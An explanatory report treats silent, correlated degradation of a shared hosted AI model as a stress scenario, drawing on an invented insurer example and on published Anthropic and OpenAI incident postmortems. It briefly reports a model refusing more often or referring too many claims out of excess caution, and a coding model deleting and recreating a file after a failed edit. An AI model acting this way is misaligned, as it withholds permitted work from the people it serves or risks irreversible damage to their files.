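# Silent degradation of a shared AI model as a stress scenario

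## What it means for a shared AI model to get worse without an outage

Many organisations now do part of their work with a *hosted model*, an AI model that another company, the *provider*, runs on its computers and makes available over the internet. An organisation that uses the model in its own work or products is a *deployer*, and a single model can have many deployers. If the model's answers become less accurate or more biased while the service keeps running, all of its deployers can make worse decisions during the same weeks, without the warning that an outage would give. A *stress scenario* built on this event describes a severe but plausible version of it in detail, so that an organisation or regulator can find out beforehand how much harm it would do and how well people would cope.

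In an invented example, 200 insurers use the same hosted model to sort incoming claims, and each receives 1,000 claims a day. The model marks each claim for immediate payment, review by a human adjuster, or referral to the fraud team. It normally gets 4% of claims wrong, which makes 40 mistakes a day at each insurer and 8,000 across the sector. A fault at the provider then raises the error rate to 6%. The *excess error* is the error rate during the fault minus the normal rate, here two percentage points. It adds 4,000 wrong decisions a day across the sector (200 × 1,000 × 0.02), but only 20 at each insurer.

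Insurers do use AI for this kind of work. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance to the companies it regulates, lists claim management and fraud detection among current uses. Under the bulletin, insurers must meet the same legal standards whatever tools they use, and the office expects their controls to cover AI bought from outside vendors. An insurer in the example would therefore be responsible for the 20 extra mistakes even though the provider caused them.

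### How a request travels

The insurer's software puts the text of a claim into a message, adds instructions for sorting it, and sends the message to an *endpoint*, the named address for requests to a particular model. The provider's *serving layer* is the hardware and software that route requests to the model and produce its output. Some deployers buy a finished product instead of direct access, which adds a *product layer* of standing instructions, default settings and memory handling around the model. Others send their requests through a gateway, which is software that forwards them to one provider or another.

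A change at any of these points can alter the answer. When a software dependency changes, it usually gets a new version number, and the customer decides when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes hosted models as dependencies that break this rule. Providers update the model, its safety policies and the serving layer behind an unchanged endpoint, and in documented cases quality fell as a result.

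The insurer receives the model's text along with a three-digit status code from HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. According to Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes*, codes from 200 to 299 mean that the request succeeded, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed. The code describes the exchange of messages, not the quality of the text. If the model assigns an honest claim for a burst pipe to the fraud pile, the reply can still be well formed, arrive on time, and carry code 200.

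### What the dashboard counts

Engineers monitor a service like this on a dashboard of summary figures and set alerts that notify someone when a figure crosses a limit. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, recommends four measurements: delay, traffic, errors, and how full the system is. A deployer can see the first three from its own side. In the insurer example, the number of claims sent, the number of replies received, the response time, and the number of failed requests all stay the same.

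Google's engineers count a success code attached to the wrong content as an error, and they add that only end-to-end tests, which send a real request and check what comes back, can catch it. That check is easy for a web page, because someone knows what the page should contain. With an insurance claim, an adjuster has to work through the file before anyone knows which pile the claim belonged in. An *audited case* is a model decision that someone has checked against the correct answer. Most claims never become audited cases, so the dashboard has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

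Some teams try to get around this with measurements that need no correct answer, such as how consistent a model's output is from one moment to the next. These can be badly misleading, because a model can be consistently wrong. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from the observation that "a deployed system does not observe accuracy" and reports an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in long conversations. Between the first five turns and the last twenty of a hundred, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The growing conversation history caused this decline, not a provider's fault, but the measurement would have the same problem in either case.

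Contracts measure availability much as the dashboard does. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, which covers Amazon's platform for hosted models, defines availability as the percentage of requests that do not fail with an error, averaged over five-minute intervals. An error is a request that returns a 500 code. A customer earns a credit of 10% of the month's charges if availability drops below 99.9%, and a larger credit if it drops further. To claim the credit, the customer must send in logs that document the errors. An insurer whose rate of wrong answers had gone from 4% to 6% would have no such logs, because its 60 wrong answers a day count as successful requests under these terms.

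Even an obvious failure can be reported as a success. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted models, records providers that returned success codes with an error message inside the reply. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) found gateway software that ended a half-finished reply with code 200 and billed it as complete, and a gateway that switched to a different provider after an error and still reported success. These findings show that a dashboard can indicate a healthy service while the output is plainly broken, but neither paper gives a rate for these faults in everyday traffic.

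### Silent, correlated, drifting

*Silent degradation* is a loss of output quality while the service stays up and returns no error messages. It can affect a single deployer, for instance through a bug in its own gateway. *Correlated degradation* is a loss of quality that affects many deployers in the same period from a common cause. The insurer example combines the two, which makes it a problem for the whole sector. If only one insurer makes 20 extra mistakes a day, the problem is limited to its claims department. When 200 insurers have the same problem, a customer who moves to a competitor meets the same model there, and an insurer that compares its figures with the industry average finds nothing unusual because the average has moved too. The precondition for correlated degradation is described in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which says that advances in AI are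 deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

*Drift* is a change over time in how well a model performs, because either the model or the world it is applied to has changed. Different groups use the word for different causes. The Wisconsin bulletin defines "model drift" as decay caused by a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it now receives, which is a change in the world rather than in the model. Chishti and colleagues use "behavioral drift" for changes that the provider makes. A deployer who watches for only one of these will miss the other. Drift can also improve performance, or help one task while hurting another.

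### Three forms of getting worse

Lower accuracy is the simplest form and the one in the example: more claims in the wrong pile, with no pattern as to whose.

A shift in tone or behaviour is harder to score. The model might become more cautious and pass every doubtful claim to an adjuster, or become more agreeable and accept the claimant's account too readily. Chishti and colleagues' definition includes more frequent refusals of requests the model used to handle, and output that no longer fits the format the deployer's software expects. Format failures are the easiest of these changes to notice, because the insurer's program may stop when it cannot read the reply. Excess caution can be harder to notice, because each referral to an adjuster looks defensible by itself and the harm shows up as a growing queue in another department.

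The third form is bias against one group, which an overall error rate can hide. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 daily claims come from people who write in a second language. If daily mistakes rise from 40 to 60 and all the additional mistakes affect this group, its error rate rises from 4% to 24% while everyone else's stays at 4%. If instead the group's error rate rises to 13% and the rate for the other 900 claimants falls to 3%, the insurer still makes 40 mistakes a day, and an audit that checks only the total will miss the change. The Wisconsin bulletin requires that insurers' decisions be neither inaccurate nor unfairly discriminatory, and an insurer could breach the second requirement even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

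### The same day with an outage

When the provider's service fails outright, requests return an error code in the 500s. For one such code, 503, AWS advises customers to retry at increasing intervals and, if the error persists, to switch to another AWS region. Software can do much of this automatically. An alert reaches an engineer within minutes, and each insurer turns to its fallback, which may be a second model, a team of people or a queue. The service makes no sorting errors during the outage because it sorts no claims. When it comes back, each insurer knows exactly which claims the outage affected.

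The rise from 4% to 6% produces no error code at nine, so the software that would switch to another region stays idle. A second attempt would only fetch another answer from the same model, and the staff have no reason to open the fallback plan. By evening every insurer has sorted its 1,000 claims, and some of the misplaced ones have already led to a payment or a letter. The next day, each insurer sorts another 1,000. This continues through the *time to detection*, the time from the start of the fault until someone establishes that quality has fallen, and then until the insurers stop using the model. A *look-back* follows, in which they review decisions already made with the degraded model to find and correct the wrong ones.

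For the 200 insurers together, a one-day outage with no fallback but a queue compares as follows with ten days of silent degradation.

| | Outage, one day | Silent degradation, ten days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests that return an error | all | none |
| Claims delayed | 200,000 | none at first |
| Claims sorted by the model | none | 2,000,000 |
| Extra wrong decisions | none | 40,000 |
| Claims to go through afterwards | the 200,000 in the queue | up to 2,000,000 |

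Over a single day, the outage may well be the worse event, since it delays 200,000 decisions while silent degradation adds 4,000 wrong ones. Silent degradation becomes worse as its errors accumulate, though this could take much longer for a deployer whose users need an answer at once. The last row of the table also matters, because 80,000 of the 120,000 wrong decisions the model makes over ten days would have happened anyway, and a reviewer who opens a file cannot tell whether its mistake is one of them.

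Engineers who run gateways make the same distinction. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) divide failures into loud ones, which set off alarms and get fixed within hours or days, and silent ones, which pass every health check and persist because nobody is looking for them. They consider silent failures more severe, but their evidence is thin. The catalogue has five entries, only two of them silent, and the category for changes in the model's own behaviour is empty because they could not document a case to their standard. They also work for a company in the gateway business.

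People do notice bad output. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures reported by users of open-source language models and found that 33.9% concerned the quality of the generated text. But those failures include meaningless and repetitive text, which anyone can spot, whereas a claim sorted into the wrong pile looks like one sorted correctly. Ordinary alerting practice also discourages acting on a vague suspicion. Google's guidance is that an alert should almost never fire merely because something seems odd, since engineers who get too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones. That is sensible for outages, but twenty extra mistakes in a thousand claims would also seem merely odd, and so would rarely trigger an alert.

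### From event to stress scenario

Financial regulators have the most practice with stress scenarios. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* describes tests of single institutions, exploratory exercises that cover a whole market or the whole financial system, and operational tests for disruptions such as cyber attacks. The operational work has mostly treated failures as outages. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* describes disruptions after which firms "cannot provide their services for a period". In the scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank*, part of the UK government's register of national risks, customers are locked out of their accounts.

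The nearest precedent for silent degradation is a 2022 test in which the Bank of England asked firms to work through an attack that corrupted the data in a retail payment system. The test was a desktop exercise with no pass mark, and one of its questions was how quickly firms could identify what kind of disruption they faced.

AI has since entered the programme, chiefly as a cyber threat. When a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests, deputy governor Sarah Breeden replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational testing. An industry taskforce had already published two such scenarios, both about attackers who use AI. The Bank's 2027 operational test will include sophisticated cyber incidents involving advanced AI and the disruption that follows, according to Business Quarter's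 *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI is one of several options for the next system-wide exercise. The worries it lists are trading agents that all react alike, weak cyber defences and a fall in AI share prices. A model that keeps answering but is wrong more often, with no attacker involved, is a different problem from any of these.

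Building a scenario around it takes five tasks, in this order:

1. Choose the fault. The designers settle on one concrete cause, such as a serving error, a model update or a change in the world that leaves the model behind, because the cause affects every later estimate.
2. Estimate the spread. The figure of 4,000 assumes that the fault reaches every request from all 200 insurers. If it reached one request in ten, with the same rise in errors on those requests, the figure would be 400.
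3. Estimate the time to detection, which depends largely on how many audited cases each deployer has and how soon the results come in.
4. Calculate the damage. This means multiplying the daily excess by the number of days and then putting a cost on each kind of mistake, since a wrongful fraud referral and an overpayment harm different people.
5. Rehearse the response. Staff at the deployers, and ideally at the provider, practise deciding when to stop using the model, what to use in its place and how far back the look-back should go.

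## Choosing the fault: errors in how the model is served or configured

Scenario designers can copy a fault from three published investigations by Anthropic and OpenAI into complaints that their models had become worse. All three give enough detail to do this. The faults were in the serving layer or the product layer around the model, and none came from retraining a model.

All three investigations began with complaints, many of them from programmers, who use a model all day and quickly find out whether its code runs. An insurer's claims staff get no such feedback. The published cases therefore include only faults that somebody noticed, and a scenario writer can reasonably make a fault harder to notice or longer-lasting than any of them.

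### Serving faults: Anthropic, August to September 2025

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through its own API (application programming interface, which a deployer's software uses to send requests), Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Each kind needs its own adjustments, so a single model has several implementations, which should all give equally good answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of those answers worse.

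The longest of them was a routing error. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August, its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers (load balancing), and many more short requests went to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* gives the same figure.

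Anthropic did not explain why servers built for long texts did worse on short ones. A reader in an online discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* guessed that these servers compress or skip part of the stored text to save memory. Anthropic also did not publish how much worse the answers were, which is the number a scenario writer would most want.

A deployer's exposure depended heavily on which platform it used to reach the model. On Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. On Vertex AI, fewer than one request in 250,000 (0.0004%) was misrouted between 27 August and 16 September. An insurer sending 1,000 claims a day to Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would probably have had none misrouted in those three weeks. At the 0.8% rate, it would have had about eight misrouted a day.

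These averages don't show how unevenly the fault fell on users. Anthropic's routing was *sticky*, meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Sticky routing is useful because a server that already holds the start of a conversation can continue it with less computation, but it also concentrates a fault on fewer conversations. Suppose an insurer's model handles each claim in a conversation of ten messages, and 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server. If each message were routed independently, about 77 claims in 1,000 would contain at least one weak reply (1 − 0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.077). If each conversation stayed on the server that received its first message, the fault would reach only eight claims in 1,000, but every reply in those eight would come from the wrong server. Concentrating the fault is probably worse for the customers it reaches,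 because a model can often recover from one bad reply.

Anthropic's routing fell between those extremes. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Others saw nothing unusual, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

The output corruption was much easier to see. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it knows, and sampling software picks from the likely ones. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimisation meant to speed up the process then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

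The corruption affected the Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that Anthropic had earlier reported serving bugs in those two Opus models that lasted 56.5 hours. The duration and the models affected suggest that this was the same fault. Neither Bedrock nor Vertex AI had the problem.

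The last of the three faults was in the compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. It arose from an earlier repair:

1. To choose the next token, the sampling software first needs a shortlist of the most probable ones. Anthropic's TPU code used a fast approximate method to find them.
2. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token was the most probable. The best token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether. Anthropic noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
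3. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the disagreement. They took out the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary.
4. The workaround had been hiding a different bug. For some model configurations, and some numbers of requests processed together, the approximate method returned completely wrong tokens.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. Its behaviour changed with unrelated operations before or after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice on its status page, reports a bug that affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to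 5 September. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* gives 12 September as the end date for the compiler bug on the older Opus 3. Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks, had engineers try new versions by hand, and released changes to a small group of users first. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation of why these checks failed. The evaluations missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the failures. That restriction is worth keeping in a scenario because a provider that handles insurance claims should be under at least as strict a rule.

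Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when they became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Anthropic released the routing fix on 4 September.

Anthropic gave public notice later, on 9 September, when it announced that it had resolved two bugs, thanked users for detailed reports, and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It closed the incident on 17 September, but according to FAUN.dev's timeline the routing fix did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September. A deployer that relied on the provider's notice that the incident was over could therefore have set the wrong end date for its look-back.

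Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems, and better tools for tracing complaints. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. According to InfoQ, software developer Mike Hearn objected that the company was relying on evaluations when it lacked unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. His objection is reasonable for the compiler bug, because a unit test could compare the fast method's shortlist with an exact one. But the bug appeared only under certain conditions, so a simple test might well have passed. No unit test of the sampling code would have caught the routing error.

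### Product-layer faults: Anthropic, March to April 2026

The next spring, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the product layer, which also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents). The changes did not affect the API, so a deployer that sent its own requests directly to the same models would not have had these problems.

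Anthropic made the earliest change on purpose. Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning generally gives better output but takes longer. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and for some users the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had given slightly lower quality and much less delay on most tasks. It explained its reasons in a message in the product.

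Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. Its internal tests had detected the loss of quality before release, but Anthropic had judged the loss acceptable. In a scenario, a change like this could appear in the provider's release notes on the first day, and a deployer's staff might read it and see no reason to act.

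A bug appeared on 26 March. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in each request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous code changes. The provider also keeps a temporary processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, because reusing it costs less than processing the text again. The cache expires after a period of inactivity. Engineers reasoned that when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away, Claude Code could save money by deleting old reasoning once, since the provider would have to process the conversation again anyway.

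Instead, Claude Code deleted old reasoning on every later turn until the session ended. The model kept only its most recent block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message during an action, it lost even the reasoning behind that action. It became forgetful, repeated itself, and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. A deployer that monitored its spending might have noticed this fault before one that monitored only error codes.

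The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to find: an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers, and a new way of displaying the model's reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code to two Claude models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

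The final change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between actions, such as opening a file, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

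The changes started on different dates and reached different users, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. The company has since promised to have more employees use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and more gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

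The total damage is uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the security company TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That is much larger than Anthropic's 3% figure, which isolates the effect of one instruction on one evaluation. TrustedSec measured whatever its staff experienced, which could include several faults at once and any change in the work itself.

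Nolan also cited a test by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models gives almost no information about the faults of March and April. A scenario writer should treat 3% as a measured effect of one small change and 47% as a customer's estimate, and not average them.

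The company's early response is also useful for designing an exercise. According to Nolan, Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and executives later pointed to deliberate changes already listed in its public changelog. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, after the last fix. Deployers should be able to call the provider and be told by someone who believes it that the model is working normally.

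### A search with no single culprit: OpenAI Codex, October 2025

Users made similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's search for the cause. OpenAI's own use of the tool and its main product figures had shown no immediate sign of trouble. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, and concluded that several small ones had combined with changes in how people used the product.

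To find the cause, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. It improved the command for sending feedback so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had produced it. Soon they were sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also removed over 60 switches that turned individual features on or off, which reduced the number of possible explanations. A dedicated group spent a working week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

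One cause was hardware. The team trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on factors such as software version, time of day and machine type. It also ran evaluations on each machine type. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and the user data gave this some support, so OpenAI took them out of service. It did not publish what share of traffic they handled or how long they had performed worse. For a scenario writer, this is a fault with no start date, because quality depends on which machine handles a request and can vary without any change by the deployer or release by the provider.

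Another was the way Codex handled long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the old text and continues from the summary, a process the team calls compaction. If the session fills the window again, the result is a summary of a summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as compactions in a session increased, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. OpenAI changed the software to avoid nested summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

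This kind of loss can grow without any update. If claims handlers start keeping one conversation open all day instead of starting a new one for each claim, they will trigger compaction more often, and their results may worsen even while a test question in a new conversation still gets a good answer. Tibo also reported that customers were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and recommended simpler set-ups for the best results.

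The sampling bug resembled Anthropic's output corruption on a smaller scale. Codex sometimes restricts which tokens the model can generate next so that the output fits a required format. A mistake in this restriction produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model could switch languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English answer about code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions and was about to release a fix when it published its findings on 31 October.

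Engineers also found that when Codex failed to apply a change to a file, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it between the two steps. The team found two stray line breaks in the text that describes the available tools but concluded that they did no harm. It also ruled out web search and two months of changes to the standing instructions.

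The investigation missed a problem that a developer, Fitch, described in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Fitch traced a slowdown to a security measure that had been in Codex since 1 October. When Codex started, the measure deleted certain settings that tell other software where to find its libraries. Programs that Codex ran on a user's computer could then fall back to much slower versions of those libraries without an error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239. Logging and diagnostic tools didn't record the deletion because it happened before they started, and it affected only computers with particular set-ups. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January, a day after Fitch reported the cause and 100 days after the first affected release, and credited Fitch in the release notes.

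Fitch's fault slowed the tools around the model but did not make the model's answers worse, so it is not strictly a case of silent degradation. It may still have contributed to the complaints. The Codex team had noticed the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to GPT-5-Codex being designed for persistence. Slow tools could produce the same pattern, though nobody has shown that they did in those sessions. Even a well-staffed team can finish an investigation with a fault still in the product, so an exercise could include a provider that announces a fix for one fault while another continues.

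### Notices from the second half of 2026

Later material from OpenAI contains less to copy, but it shows that the same settings still matter. Android Authority reported that in July 2026 the company briefly reduced the reasoning of its GPT-5.6 model in a test, then restored it. The company also cut the context size limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 to reduce usage. With a smaller limit, long sessions fill up sooner, which would cause more summarising if Codex still handled long sessions as it did in 2025.

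OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* suggests how much worse a model can perform when it loses its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. When OpenAI turned on compaction and a setting that retained the model's reasoning, scores on the public tasks tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The Claude Code bug involved a different model and different work, so these results don't measure its effect. They are consistent with the finding that repeated compaction hurts, because a summary can leave something out each time and still be better than losing the material.

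On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, which covered three parts of its API. The first entry gave no cause and left unclear whether the answers had become worse or only slower. It is a realistic first message for participants in an exercise, because a deployer that reads it still has to decide whether to stop using the model.

### Choosing among the faults

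The choice of fault depends on how users reach the model. The invented insurers send their claims to an API, so a scenario for them should use a serving fault or a mistake in the instructions each insurer writes. The changes to Claude Code would not have affected them. But if many insurers bought the same claims product from one software company, one badly worded instruction in that product could affect all of them on the same day.

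The fault also has to affect enough requests to explain the rise in errors. In the example, the error rate rose from 4% to 6%. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would add less than 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. If 16% of requests were misrouted, those requests would need an error rate of 16.5% instead of 4% (0.16 × 12.5 points = 2 points). That is conceivable, but misrouting reached 16% only in the worst hour of a month-long fault. A writer who assumes ten days at that level goes beyond the documented case and should label it as an assumption.

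A change that reaches every request can do more damage than one that reaches only some, even if its effect on each request is much smaller. If a 3% loss like the one from the length limit carried over to claims sorting, the error rate would rise from 4% to about 7%, adding 6,000 wrong decisions a day across the 200 insurers. But the loss may not carry over, because Anthropic measured it in a programming product, and a word limit might not affect a model that only has to name one of three piles. A cut in reasoning effort is the safer choice for a claims scenario, because less reasoning could plausibly hurt any task that involves weighing evidence.

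Corrupted output is a poor test of slow detection, because someone will notice Korean text in the middle of an English letter within hours. Misrouting and weaker hardware are better tests, since they produce ordinary-looking answers that are wrong somewhat more often. Corrupted output could still serve as a decoy, because staff who fix the strange characters may conclude that the problem is over while less visible faults remain. In September 2025, a visible fault overlapped with less visible ones.

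Most of the faults, including the lower effort setting, the deleted reasoning and the approximate search for likely tokens, began with an attempt to make the service faster or cheaper. The length limit also reduced how much text the model produced. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power in spring 2026. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has said that it never degrades its models on purpose, and its technical explanation accounts for the faults without deliberate degradation. A scenario can therefore open during heavy demand, when engineers are making many such changes, without assuming bad faith by the provider.

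The durations below run from the start of the fault to the fix.

| Fault | Provider | Share hit | Duration | Route of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Anthropic, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests; 16% in the worst hour | 30 days on its own API; about 20 on Vertex AI; not fully fixed on Bedrock until 18 September | User complaints, then an internal investigation |
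| Corrupted output | Anthropic, 2025 | No figure published | About 3 days on Opus 4 and 4.1; 8 on Sonnet 4 | User complaints about odd characters and broken code |
| Compiler bug in choosing the next token | Anthropic, 2025 | No figure published | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5; 17 on Opus 3 | Investigation of complaints; later user reports for Opus 3 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Anthropic, 2026 | Everyone who kept the default, which was most users | 34 days | Internal tests beforehand; user complaints led to the reversal |
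| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Anthropic, 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | 15 days | User reports; over a week to confirm the cause |
| Limit on the length of replies | Anthropic, 2026 | Potentially every session with the new instruction | 4 days | Removal of instructions line by line, with broader evaluations |
| Weaker older hardware | OpenAI, 2025 | No figure published | Unknown | Evaluations on each type of machine, with data on user retention |
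| Repeated summarising of long sessions | OpenAI, 2025 | A growing share of sessions | Gradual, with no clear start | User feedback, then evaluations |
| Sampling bug that switched languages | OpenAI, 2025 | Under 0.25% of sessions | Unknown | Code investigation, then a match with user reports |

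## Choosing the fault: model updates that change accuracy, tone or bias

The faults described so far did not change the model itself. A provider can also train its model further and release the new version under the name customers already use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists such updates among the reasons a model that passed its safety tests on release may not be the same model a month later. An update can affect every request sent to that name, and the provider normally believes it is an improvement.

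### What a model name points to

OpenAI sells access to its models under two kinds of name. A *snapshot* is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. The shorter name gpt-realtime-mini is an *alias*, which points to whichever snapshot OpenAI chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its public list of API changes, records that the company pointed this alias to a December snapshot on 13 January 2026. Deployers whose software used the alias got a different model that day, while those that had *pinned* the October version, by writing its full dated name into their software, kept the old one.

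Some models have no dated version to pin. The alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released or replaced the snapshot behind it five times between May and October 2026, most recently on 7 October. OpenAI's documentation page *Chat Latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the only name it lists is chat-latest itself. Its *GPT-5 Chat* page likewise lists only the alias for an earlier model, gpt-5-chat-latest. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers asked for a dated version of that model. One had found after much trial and error that it did the job better than the standard GPT-5. Deployers can avoid this problem by following OpenAI's recommendation to use other models in production.

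OpenAI's API reference, in a copy hosted by Apidog, classes differences in how two model snapshots respond to the same prompt as backwards-compatible, a label for changes that should not stop a customer's software from working. It advises customers to pin a version and write their own tests.

Pinning a model fixes its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output, but not the software that runs it. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and said the weights had not changed. Nothing suggests that quality fell, but Anthropic's serving faults also began with changes of this kind. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a bug in image encoding that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that used either model to assess photographs of damaged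 cars could have had worse results without any change of version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) therefore treats the date a model was served, as well as its version, as part of what an experiment measures.

Pinned versions also expire. *Deprecation notice*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, concerns a long list of models due to shut down in 2026. One developer complained that a version listed for shutdown in October had already stopped working in March. Aliases can disappear too. According to *When Better Means Less* (2026), OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the retirement date for chatgpt-4o-latest and directed its users to two newer models. Pinning therefore postpones a change and gives the deployer time to test the replacement. But every deployer pinned to the same version has to leave it by the same date, so a group of insurers that each pinned as a precaution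 could still switch to a worse model in the same month.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of such a change. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long since been replaced. Both snapshots of each model received the same questions on eight tasks, with a setting that keeps random variation low. GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks were as follows.

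| Task | What the figure counts | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling prime from composite numbers | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
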